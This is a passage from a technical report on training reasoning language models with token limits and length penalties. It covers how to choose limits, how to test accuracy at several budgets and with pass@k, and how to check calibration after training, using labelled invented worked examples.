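| ThinkPrune | 4K, 3K, 2K | 27.1% | 5,631 | 32K |
| DLER | 4K | 34.4% | 3,551 | 32K |
| DA-DLER | 4K, then 2K or 4K | 34.4% | 2,888 | 32K |

Schedules that reach 16K or more give the highest accuracy, and fixed low limits give the shortest responses. DLER was more accurate than ThinkPrune and gave shorter responses, without using a gradual schedule. This supports DLER's argument about optimisation, but DLER also trained on about 16 times as many problems. ThinkPrune's model still averaged 5,631 tokens here after training with a final limit of 2K, so a training limit influences the length of later responses but doesn't cap it.

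### A worked procedure

The developer should first sample the starting model at a generous limit, for example eight responses to each of 500 training problems at 32K tokens. The developer can then use the saved responses to work out the effect of any lower limit without sampling again. The figures below are invented and assume a model that answers 70% of these problems correctly at 32K.

| Candidate limit | Responses truncated | Correct responses lost | Accuracy within the limit |
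|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 55% | 45% | 38.5% |
| 8,000 | 30% | 18% | 57.4% |
| 16,000 | 12% | 5% | 66.5% |
| 24,000 | 7% | 2% | 68.6% |

For the highest accuracy, a sensible final limit is the lowest one that cuts off no more than about 10% of responses, which is 24,000 tokens here. Responses may grow into the extra room during training. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that they lengthened under GRPO even on problems that the model already solved every time. But in runs listed by *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, response lengths settled well below the limit, at about 9,000 tokens under a 24,000 limit for Light-R1 and about 5,000 for *DAPO*, a quarter of its limit. The developer can save time by starting with easier problems at a limit of 8,000, then raising it to 16,000 and finally 24,000.

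A limit of 8,000 tokens is a safe first step for shortening this model's responses. Starting at 4,000 would fail nearly half of the correct responses, so that limit needs the full DLER recipe and at least 16 responses per problem. In either case, the developer should recompute pass rates at the chosen limit and begin mainly with problems that the model solves more than half the time.

During training, four checks help to decide when to change the limit:

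1. Wait until average length has levelled off. Before that, the model is still adapting and its accuracy says little about the limit.
2. Raise the limit if accuracy on held-out problems has stopped improving, correct responses are bunching just below the limit, and many truncated responses reach the right answer when allowed to continue. If only wrong responses are pressing against it, leave it alone.
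3. Lower the limit only after accuracy, measured at 32K, has recovered to within a margin fixed in advance. Two points on a large set of hard problems is a stricter test than 10% of the starting score.
4. If accuracy drops sharply after a small reduction, go back to the last checkpoint from the previous limit and stop there, since the model may have reached the kind of threshold seen in QwQ-32B.

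Whenever the training problems change, the truncation rate needs to be measured again, because a limit that truncated 7% of responses to the old problems may truncate 25% of responses to harder ones.

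## Checking accuracy after training

The same trained model can score much higher or much lower than its starting model, depending on the token limit in the test. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with plain GRPO and an 8K-token limit. They tested it on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 16 responses to each.

| Test limit | Starting model | After training at 8K | Difference in points |
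|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22.4 |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41.2 |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22.3 |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% | −8.9 |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22.3 |

The trained model scored 22 points higher than the starting model at a 16K-token limit but 22 points lower at 64K, so testing at only one of these limits would be misleading. The starting model hit the limit in 95% of its responses at 8K but in only 7% at 64K, so each increase in the limit let it finish more problems. The trained model no longer used the extra room, averaging about 6,000 tokens per response at the 64K limit, compared with 27,000 before training.

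The team calls this effect budget internalization. It appeared in all 18 runs of the main experiment, which covered three model families, two training limits per family and three random seeds per limit.

### Test at several token budgets

Wu and colleagues tested their models at limits from 2K to 32K tokens and found that the ranking of penalties changed with the limit. At 2K, the Kimi k1.5 penalty did best on AIME 2025 because it had shortened responses the most, so more of them fit within the limit. At 32K, it did the lasting damage already described, whereas accuracy with LASER fell and then recovered. A developer who compared the two penalties at 2K would have chosen the one that did more harm at 32K.

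Model rankings can change with the token limit even when training uses no length penalty. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on games, mathematics or code and tested them on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The mathematics-trained model led at 2K and 8K tokens, but the games-trained model led at 32K.

A developer can test a model at several length limits with only one set of responses. The developer samples at the highest limit, saves each response's length, and counts a response as correct at a lower limit only if it was right and finished within that limit. The highest limit should be one at which the starting model finishes nearly all its responses. Otherwise the comparison understates the accuracy that the starting model would have reached with a higher limit.

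A low token limit creates the opposite problem, because the starting model may know the answer but run out of tokens before writing it. To check this, Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the starting model at the limit and made it answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this raised its accuracy at 4K tokens from 4% to 60%. The model trained at 4K scored only about 69% on these questions even with 64K tokens, so most of its apparent gain at 4K probably came from learning to finish within the limit. On AIME, interrupting the starting model raised its accuracy at 4K only from 0.6% to 9.4%. The model trained at 4K reached roughly 35%, so training had taught it to solve these problems in fewer tokens.

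Removing the 4K-trained model's final answer and adding the word "Wait" up to four times, to make it think for longer, added about 2,600 tokens per AIME response but did not improve accuracy at 64K. Developers therefore can't count on prompting to recover accuracy lost by training with a short limit.

Differences in training may explain why Zavidnyi and colleagues found these losses when *DLER*'s 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy at 32K after training at 4K. They used plain GRPO, with the normalisation and clipping that *DLER* says reduce accuracy, and kept the groups of responses that give no training signal. Their limits were also tight for the model. The 8K limit was less than a third of the length of its average AIME response and would have cut off 79% of its responses to the training problems. When they trained on GSM8K instead, where the limit would have cut off 24% of responses,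 the loss at 64K shrank to 6.8 points, but the gain at 8K also fell, to 11.6 points.

The games experiment suggests that a low token limit during training does not reduce accuracy if the training task rarely requires longer responses. The games-trained model could write only 4,096 tokens per turn during training, yet its AIME 2025 score stayed at 85% when tested with a limit of about 65,000 tokens. This is only weak evidence because the two teams' training methods also differed in other ways.

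Changing how the reward treats truncated responses did not prevent the loss of accuracy at 64K. Accuracy fell by 28.8 points with a soft penalty over the last 512 tokens and by 19.1 points with overlong filtering. These were single runs, and each score has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, so they don't show which treatment is better. Making the model answer when it reached the limit during training reduced the loss to 1.6 points, but it also removed the whole gain at 8K.

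*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) combines the results at different limits into a single number. For each threshold t, it takes the share of responses that are correct and shorter than t, then averages this share over all thresholds up to the starting model's mean length. Stopping at the mean leaves out the larger budgets, where the losses above appeared. The published values also can't come from the printed formula alone. An average of these shares can't exceed the model's accuracy, but the starting model scores 94.3 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where its accuracy is 73.1%. Publishing accuracy, average length and the truncated share at each limit is safer.

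### Compare mean@k with pass@k

Training can make a model more reliable on problems it often solves while it stops solving problems it solved only occasionally. Suppose the model gives eight responses to each problem, and after training the number of correct responses rises from six to eight on one problem and falls from one to zero on another. Mean@8 rises slightly because the model has gained two correct responses and lost one, but pass@8 falls because the second problem no longer has a correct response.

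Wu and colleagues report both measures on AIME 2025 for six Qwen3 models trained with truncation on easier problems. Each model answered each of the 30 problems eight times, so the percentages convert to whole numbers of responses and problems.

| Model | Mean@8 | Correct responses out of 240 | Pass@8 | Problems solved out of 30 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 32 → 59 | 26.7% → 36.7% | 8 → 11 | 14,900 → 8,900 |
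| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 84 → 93 | 60.0% → 60.0% | 18 → 18 | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 109 → 112 | 66.7% → 70.0% | 20 → 21 | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 182 → 183 | 90.0% → 86.7% | 27 → 26 | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 158 → 161 | 86.7% → 83.3% | 26 → 25 | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 146 → 146 | 83.3% → 76.7% | 25 → 23 | 6,900 → 5,100 |

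The 8-billion-parameter model's gain on mean@8 is three responses out of 240, and its loss on pass@8 is one problem. The largest model lost two problems on pass@8. Neither loss alone is strong evidence that accuracy fell. A model that solves a problem one time in twelve has about an even chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If four of the 30 problems are like that, the pass@8 count has a standard deviation of one problem, and the difference between two tests of the same unchanged model has a standard deviation of 1.4.

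The small gains on mean@8 are equally weak evidence. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the noise in a 16-sample AIME score at 1.8 points. Eight samples would give a noisier score, so a gain of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The reported checkpoints also range from step 100 to step 1,440. If the team chose them by their AIME scores, the gains partly result from that choice. Only the smallest model's improvement, 27 more correct responses, is clearly too large to be sampling noise.

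The losses on pass@8 do form a pattern, though. All three models that started above 80% lost problems, four in total, while the three weaker ones gained four. *DLER*'s 7-billion-parameter model, which also started above 80%, lost eight points on pass@16 even though its average accuracy did not fall. If a strong model's pass@k falls, a developer should test the drop properly.

A proper test needs more responses than k. If c of n responses to a problem are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct response is

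1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem solved in 4 of 64 responses then adds 0.42 to the pass@8 total, instead of 0 or 1 depending on luck.

Testing on more problems also helps, because extra responses to the same 30 problems don't show how the model does on others. Creus Castanyer and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems, keeping all attempts at a problem together and comparing both models on the same sample. With 3,100 puzzles and three attempts at each, they could distinguish the games-trained model's 63.5% from the mathematics-trained model's 62.3%. With AIME 2025 and four attempts per problem, the 95% interval for the change from the starting model ran from −5 to +5 points. Neither estimate of uncertainty includes the variation between training runs.

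### Look for the best length

A developer who has the compute for several training runs can judge how far to shorten responses by comparing models that differ only in how training controlled length. Comparing the long and short responses of a single model doesn't answer this question. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, sorted 960 responses to 30 AIME problems by length and found that accuracy fell steadily from the shortest fifth to the longest. They conclude that the extra computation is largely unproductive, but harder problems also draw longer responses, and that alone could produce the same trend.

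Nohara and colleagues made that comparison in a study they revised in June 2026. They used *DAPO*'s recipe without its soft penalty and varied the strength of several length penalties, which produced models with different average response lengths. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they tried Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO, along with two averaging rules without a length penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used ALP and per-token averaging without a penalty. For each model and kind of task, all runs trained for the same number of steps.

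In many of these comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rise and fall described earlier appeared on all four mathematics tests and with all three penalties, and on two programming tests after separate training on code. The clearest case for Qwen3-4B-Base was AIME 2024, where the best ALP run scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

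One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best ALP run. Shorter responses saved tokens for that model but did not improve its accuracy. Another exception was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, where both Qwen3 models kept improving as responses lengthened, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. The best length may lie beyond the longest responses in these runs.

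The 64K test mentioned earlier ruled out truncation as the cause of the fall in accuracy at long lengths. Strongly penalised models train on fewer tokens, but they still did worse when every run had the same 576 GPU-hours, so too little training doesn't explain the low scores at short lengths.

Chance is harder to rule out for any single result. The 5.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is about one and a half problems, and 24.7% is the best of several ALP runs. Even if six runs of different lengths were equally good, one of the four middle lengths would have the best score two-thirds of the time. The pattern recurs across models and tasks, which is better evidence, although the four mathematics tests all used the same trained models. The result also doesn't show that 6,600 tokens is the right target for another model, because ALP changes which responses earn reward as well as how long they are.

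To explain the decline at long lengths, Nohara and colleagues looked at how answers were distributed. They grouped the responses to each problem by final answer and computed two measures:

- **Mode accuracy** is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.
- **Mode leakage** is the average share of responses that give any other answer.

In this invented example, a model with short responses and a model with long ones each answer three problems ten times. Each table cell gives the number of correct responses and whether the most common answer is right.

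| Problem | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 correct, most common answer right | 6 correct, most common answer right |
| B | 8 correct, most common answer right | 6 correct, most common answer right |
| C | 2 correct, 7 give the same wrong answer | 5 correct, the other 5 all differ |
| Average accuracy | 19/30 = 63% | 17/30 = 57% |
| Mode accuracy | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
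| Mode leakage | (1 + 2 + 3)/30 = 20% | (4 + 4 + 5)/30 = 43% |

The most common answer from the model with long responses is correct for every problem, but a single response from it is less likely to be correct. Nohara and colleagues found this pattern at long lengths in most settings. Mode accuracy kept rising while average accuracy levelled off or fell, because individual answers varied more even when the most common one was correct.

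Leakage was often high at short lengths too, but mode accuracy was low there because the model had not settled on an answer. On MATH-500, leakage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-1.7B was lowest near the lengths with the best average accuracy.

The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. Someone who takes one response should choose by average accuracy, while someone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer may do better with longer ones. But the shorter Qwen3-4B-Base responses take about half as much compute, so a fair comparison would sample nearly twice as many of them. Nohara and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Taking the most common answer also requires final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for most writing.

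A small version of this check needs three runs with the same data and number of steps: one without a length penalty, one with a mild penalty and one with a strong penalty. If the mild run scores as well as the unpenalised one on hard problems, the developer can keep the shorter responses. If scores keep rising up to the run with the longest responses, as on AIME 2025, any shortening lowers accuracy.

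### Test tasks unlike the training problems

An average over several tests can hide a drop in accuracy on one of them, even when all the tests are in mathematics. Lee and colleagues gave correct responses a bonus of up to 0.2 for brevity and compared the result with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5% with the bonus and 61.8% without it. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, it was 56.6% with the bonus and 53.3% without it. The averages over four tests were almost identical, at 56.9% and 57.0%.

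Training a model to write less on one subject also shortens its responses on others. *Correct, Concise and Complete* compares several length penalties by training Qwen3-8B with each one on mathematics alone. The table gives accuracy and average tokens. LongBench v2 asks questions about long documents, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Test | Starting model | Truncation at 8K | Soft penalty | Kimi k1.5 penalty |
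|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 68.5% / 17,402 | 61.9% / 12,758 | 58.9% / 11,944 | 50.2% / 7,475 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1% / 10,261 | 73.1% / 8,772 | 71.6% / 8,335 | 69.4% / 6,273 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.5% / 7,284 | 54.9% / 5,535 | 54.9% / 5,128 | 53.8% / 3,011 |
| LongBench v2 | 39.7% / 2,980 | 39.9% / 2,332 | 38.8% / 2,137 | 37.1% / 1,326 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5% / 1,130 | 83.8% / 959 | 83.6% / 900 | 83.7% / 537 |

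Responses became shorter on every test, but accuracy fell most on the tests where the starting model had used the most tokens. The Kimi k1.5 penalty lowered accuracy by 18 points on AIME 2025 but did not lower it on CommonsenseQA, where it halved response length. It led to about three fewer correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond and about 13 fewer out of 503 on LongBench v2.

The soft penalty column may not reflect the intended settings. The penalty was supposed to start at 8K tokens and reach its maximum at 10K. That should have been gentler than truncation at 8K, but it shortened responses more. This could have happened if the training program used 8K as the width of the penalty zone, because the penalty would then have started at 2K.

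Zavidnyi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When tested with a 64K-token limit, the Qwen model trained at 8K scored 2.2 points below its starting model on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 point below on LiveCodeBench, while using less than half as many tokens. The model trained at 4K lost about nine points on each benchmark. The small loss on LiveCodeBench probably understates the damage, because 45% of the starting model's responses there still hit the 64K limit. Training on Reasoning Gym puzzles at 4K also shortened responses on AIME and lowered accuracy there by 25 points at the 64K limit.

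Testing only on held-out problems from the training topics may miss accuracy lost to a short token limit. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on some mathematical topics at several token limits and tested them on other topics. Accuracy on the unfamiliar topics could keep rising with the training limit after accuracy on the familiar ones had levelled off. They suggest that many different solutions can fit the training problems equally well, and that longer reasoning favours those that also work elsewhere. A developer who chooses the shortest limit that preserves validation accuracy should therefore also test on whole topics kept out of training.

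Outside mathematics and code, the evidence is narrow. GPQA-Diamond, LongBench v2 and CommonsenseQA are all multiple-choice tests. So is MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions that *Leash* (2025) used along with GPQA to test its length penalty. On these tests, a model can pick the right letter after very little reasoning or through a shortcut, and no one checks whether its explanation is complete. *PACE* (2026), which proposes another way to compress reasoning, calls for a broader study of when shortening transfers to other domains.

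None of these studies measured how length training on mathematics affects creative writing, summaries, translation or extended conversation. Wu and colleagues name creative writing as future work, and *Correct, Concise and Complete* leaves out tasks that depend less on written reasoning. The chat results for GR³ come from a model trained on chat, so they don't show the effect of training on mathematics. A developer whose users need such work has to test the model on it directly, for example by having reviewers compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which.

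## Checking calibration after training

Length training can make a model's confidence less useful even when accuracy doesn't change. People use confidence to decide which answers to check, and programs use it to decide which problems to pass to a stronger model. If a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, people will check too few answers and programs will pass on too few problems.

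### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer asks the model to state a confidence with each answer, sorts the responses into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (responses in bin / all responses) × |accuracy − average confidence|

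The table works through 100 invented responses.

| Stated confidence | Responses | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 too high | 9.00 |
| 75% | 25 | 16 | 64% | 11 too high | 2.75 |
| 45% | 15 | 9 | 60% | 15 too low | 2.25 |

The ECE is 14 points. Net overconfidence is also useful to report because ECE ignores the direction of each gap. Average confidence is 82.5% and accuracy is 73%, so the model is overconfident by 9.5 points overall.

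A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model which always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, that would mean stating 73% every time. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.61 in the example, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and this ability to separate right from wrong answers.

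A fall in AUROC is harder to fix than a rise in ECE. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, a developer can relabel them as 80%. But relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence.

A developer can also measure confidence by agreement, which is the share of sampled responses to the same problem that give the most common answer. If six of eight responses end in 42, the confidence in 42 is 75%, regardless of the confidence stated in the responses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that stated confidence can vary even among responses with the same answer. Length training can change how often the responses agree while stated confidence stays at 95%. Measuring agreement requires several responses per problem, and a mistake that appears in every response gets 100% confidence.

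### Why a penalty near the limit can favour guessing

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards already fail to penalize guessing, because a wrong guess scores no worse than any other failure. The calculation below uses *DAPO*'s reward values but is this report's own, not a published result. It suggests that a soft penalty just below the length limit increases the incentive to guess.

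Suppose a model has reached the edge of the penalty zone without solving the problem. It can stop and give an answer that has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, this guess has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. It can instead continue, with a 60% chance of finishing before the limit and a 70% chance of being right if it finishes.

If truncation counts only as wrong, continuing is worth

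0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.16

so the model does better to continue. With the soft penalty, a truncated response scores −2. If finishing inside the zone costs 0.5 on average, continuing is worth

0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.86

and the guess earns more, although continuing would produce a correct answer 42% of the time rather than 20%.

The next table extends the calculation to other ways of setting the penalty. Guessing earns more reward than continuing when the chance of being right is above the value in the last column.

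| Reward | Guess | Continue | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1, no length penalty | −0.60 | −0.16 | 42% |
| 1 and −1, penalty on every response | −0.60 | −0.86 | 7% |
| 1 and −1, penalty on correct responses only | −0.60 | −0.37 | 31.5% |
| 1 and 0, penalty on every response | 0.20 | −0.28 | Any chance, even zero |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty counts twice as much, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than continuing. Penalising only correct responses, or using a smaller penalty, keeps most of the incentive to continue. In the second row, continuing is better again once the maximum penalty drops below about 0.63.

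The argument has limits. A model has no exact token count, so it can learn only a rough tendency to stop earlier. GRPO compares whole responses, not stopping and continuing at a single point. The model may also respond by reasoning more efficiently, which is what the developer wants. A guess doesn't harm calibration if the model states a suitably low confidence in it, such as 20%. But these rewards don't depend on the stated confidence, so training doesn't teach the model to lower it when it stops early.

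### Evidence from models trained to write less

Searches of arXiv found no study that measured expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training with a length penalty, though one may exist. Several studies are closely related.

Wang and colleagues measured calibration before and after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a length limit of 8,192 tokens. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. Across eight mathematics tests, its accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2% and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 34.4 to 31.5 points. Across eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge, its accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and its ECE rose from 46.9 to 51.5 points.

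If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Average confidence would then have risen from about 94% to 96% in mathematics and from about 92% to 95% elsewhere. This would mean that training made the model slightly more confident everywhere, and that the gain in accuracy hid the increase on the mathematics tests. The comparison can't show how much the length limit contributed, because the correctness reward could have had the same effect without it.

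In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with L1's length rewards but did not measure ECE. They used the part of FaithEval in which the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, and counted how often each model's response stated that the answer was missing. The last column shows results for the starting model with "Be concise." in its prompt and no further training.

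| Starting model | Before | L1-Exact | L1-Max | "Be concise." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 73.4% |

After training, the smallest model answered many more questions that it should have declined. The changes in the larger models are small enough that chance could explain them. Every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of about 500 questions, and a three-point difference on a test of that size is weak evidence. The L1 models also had extra training on correctness, so a fair test of the length reward would need a model trained the same way but without that reward. Even so, the smallest model's loss of about 15 points is reason enough to include unanswerable questions when testing a small model.

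Agreement among samples barely changed in a model trained to give shorter responses without a penalty. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct responses, which cut its output by 39% on a set of 498 problems. The share of cases in which two responses to the same problem did not both finish with the same answer fell from 11.3% to 10.6%, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.9%. These small changes suggest that calibration, as measured by agreement, held up on average, although it could have worsened on hard problems and improved on easy ones. The method doesn't penalize truncation, so it doesn't test the guessing argument.

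### Reasoning length and confidence in fixed models

Most research on reasoning length and confidence compares different amounts of reasoning without retraining the model. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their confidence at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose more than accuracy did.

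In the same study, more reasoning raised ECE by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude on questions that the model got wrong at every effort level. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so this shows that the models became surer of their mistakes. It doesn't show that calibration became worse overall, because the same rise in confidence on questions a model always answers correctly would lower ECE.

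Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) also report, in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, that overconfidence grows with the thinking budget. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked it to predict whether the scientists had labelled their confidence low, medium, high or very high, so "overconfidence" here means predicting too high a label. A model could do badly at this and still judge its own answers well, so the result has little bearing on ECE in mathematics.

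On tasks with many solutions, models were more overconfident with short reasoning than with long reasoning. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid timetable, or every subset of some numbers with a given sum. They compared the models' stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found. On the timetables, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78 points for all three model families with short reasoning, and at least 18 points lower with long reasoning. With long reasoning, ECE was in single digits for OpenAI's closed model, o4-mini, but still above 56 points for the open models, and Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables. Two of the three comparisons were between separate models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

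These results are compatible if the value of extra reasoning depends on whether it can uncover new evidence. A model that lacks a fact can reason for longer without finding it, and may only add arguments for the answer it already has. A model listing timetables can find more of them, and each new one is a sign that the earlier list was incomplete. In mathematics, a model can also find new evidence by checking a result or trying another method.

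In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had another model edit the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to remove backtracking and alternative approaches, then asked the original model to answer from the edited text. On the trivia test TriviaQA, expected calibration error rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points while accuracy stayed at about 73%. Adding "Wait" to make the model reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

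A length penalty could remove the checks that inform a model's confidence without changing its score on any accuracy test. Lorup found that 86% of the thinking tokens saved by the shortened model had come after its answer was settled. That text contributes little to the accuracy of answers, but Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence kept becoming more accurate as reasoning continued, even on questions where answer accuracy changed little. However, a retrained model might learn to state suitable confidence after a shorter check, which a model reading edited reasoning has had no chance to do.

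Changing a model's thinking budget does not change its parameters, so the model still turns a given piece of reasoning into a stated confidence in the same way. Retraining can change how it does this, and it also changes which habits remain in the shorter reasoning. The two can have quite different effects. Asking DeepScaleR to be concise lowered its score on unanswerable questions by two points, while L1 training lowered it by about 15. Results from thinking budgets are useful for choosing what to test after length training, but they are not enough to predict the outcome.

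In *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) retrained their models but inferred overconfidence from response length. They sampled ten responses to each problem and found that problems the model never solved drew shorter responses than those it solved about a fifth of the time. The model may have answered too soon, but it could also have misread the problem, given up, or been marked wrong because of a faulty reference answer. Their method, DDPO, rewards longer responses on hard problems and shorter ones on easy problems. Compared with GRPO, it cut average length by 12% and raised accuracy by 1.85%. These results support treating easy and hard problems differently, but they don't show that calibration improved, because a model may be just as confident in the same wrong answer after writing a longer response.

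Response length is also a confidence signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.47 after the effect of length was removed. A drop in hedging after length training may therefore be due only to shorter responses. If training makes all responses similar in length, users can also no longer treat a long response as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

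### Rewards that score confidence directly

A developer can reward calibration during training. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, uses

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p earns the most on average by stating p. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, RLCR reached an ECE of 14.5 points in mathematics, compared with 31.5 for correctness-only training. When they first fine-tuned the model to use a wide range of confidence values, ECE fell to 8.6. They argue that this step helps because a model that almost always states high confidence rarely tries low values, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries.

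The reward doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt on a 14-billion-parameter model in which stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

Of the studies found, only one combined a calibration reward with a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tried deducting 1 based on the number of sentences in short factual answers, with a maximum of two on one dataset. Several penalty weights failed to help, and the team taught the format by imitation instead. This result is weak evidence about responses thousands of tokens long.

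The two rewards are compatible in principle because a length penalty does not depend on the stated confidence c. For a response of any given length, stating the true probability still maximizes the expected reward. However, the penalty affects when the model stops. Under RLCR, an answer that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so the 20% guess gets 0.04 on average. If truncated responses score 0 before any penalty, the expected reward for continuing is 0.29 without a soft penalty and −0.41 with *DAPO*'s. Continuing has the higher expected reward only if the maximum penalty is below about 0.36.

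*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies a related weakness. Under RLCR, a correct answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with that confidence. Any deduction for length would put the correct answer below the wrong one. Multiplying the squared term by one third raises the minimum for a correct answer to 0.67, so the correct answer would still score higher after a length penalty smaller than that.

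Training for length first and confidence afterwards avoids the conflict. ReDoubt, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, tunes the confidence of a model that has already been trained for correctness. It lowered ECE from 31.5 to 16.9 points in mathematics and from 51.5 to 24.0 on the general tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. It is promising for length-trained models, but these results come from a model trained without a length reward.

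### A test to run before and after training

The comparison needs three models: the starting model, one trained with the length penalty, and one trained on the same data for the same number of steps but without the penalty. Without the third, a developer can't tell the effect of the penalty from that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

1. **Choose the problems.** Use several hundred with answers that a program can check, including hard ones and topics outside the training set. Avoid relying on multiple choice, where Yoon and colleagues found that the options themselves gave models clues about whether they were right. Add some unanswerable questions and score them separately.
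2. **Sample the responses.** Ask every model for an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, in the same words. Draw at least eight responses per problem, with a limit high enough for the starting model to finish nearly all of them.
3. **Compute both kinds of calibration.** Report ECE with ten equal bins, net overconfidence, the Brier score and AUROC for stated confidence. Then repeat them with agreement as the confidence and the most common answer as the prediction.
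4. **Compare confidence on wrong answers.** ECE falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence never changes. Average confidence on wrong answers, grouped by how often the starting model solved each problem, exposes this.
5. **Look for guesses.** Check whether responses bunch just below the start of the penalty zone and are less accurate than the unpenalised model's responses to the same problems. For a sample of them, cut the reasoning at 90% of its length and ask for an answer several times, as Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, do at eleven points in each response. If those answers rarely match the final one but the stated confidence is high, the model is probably guessing without admitting it.

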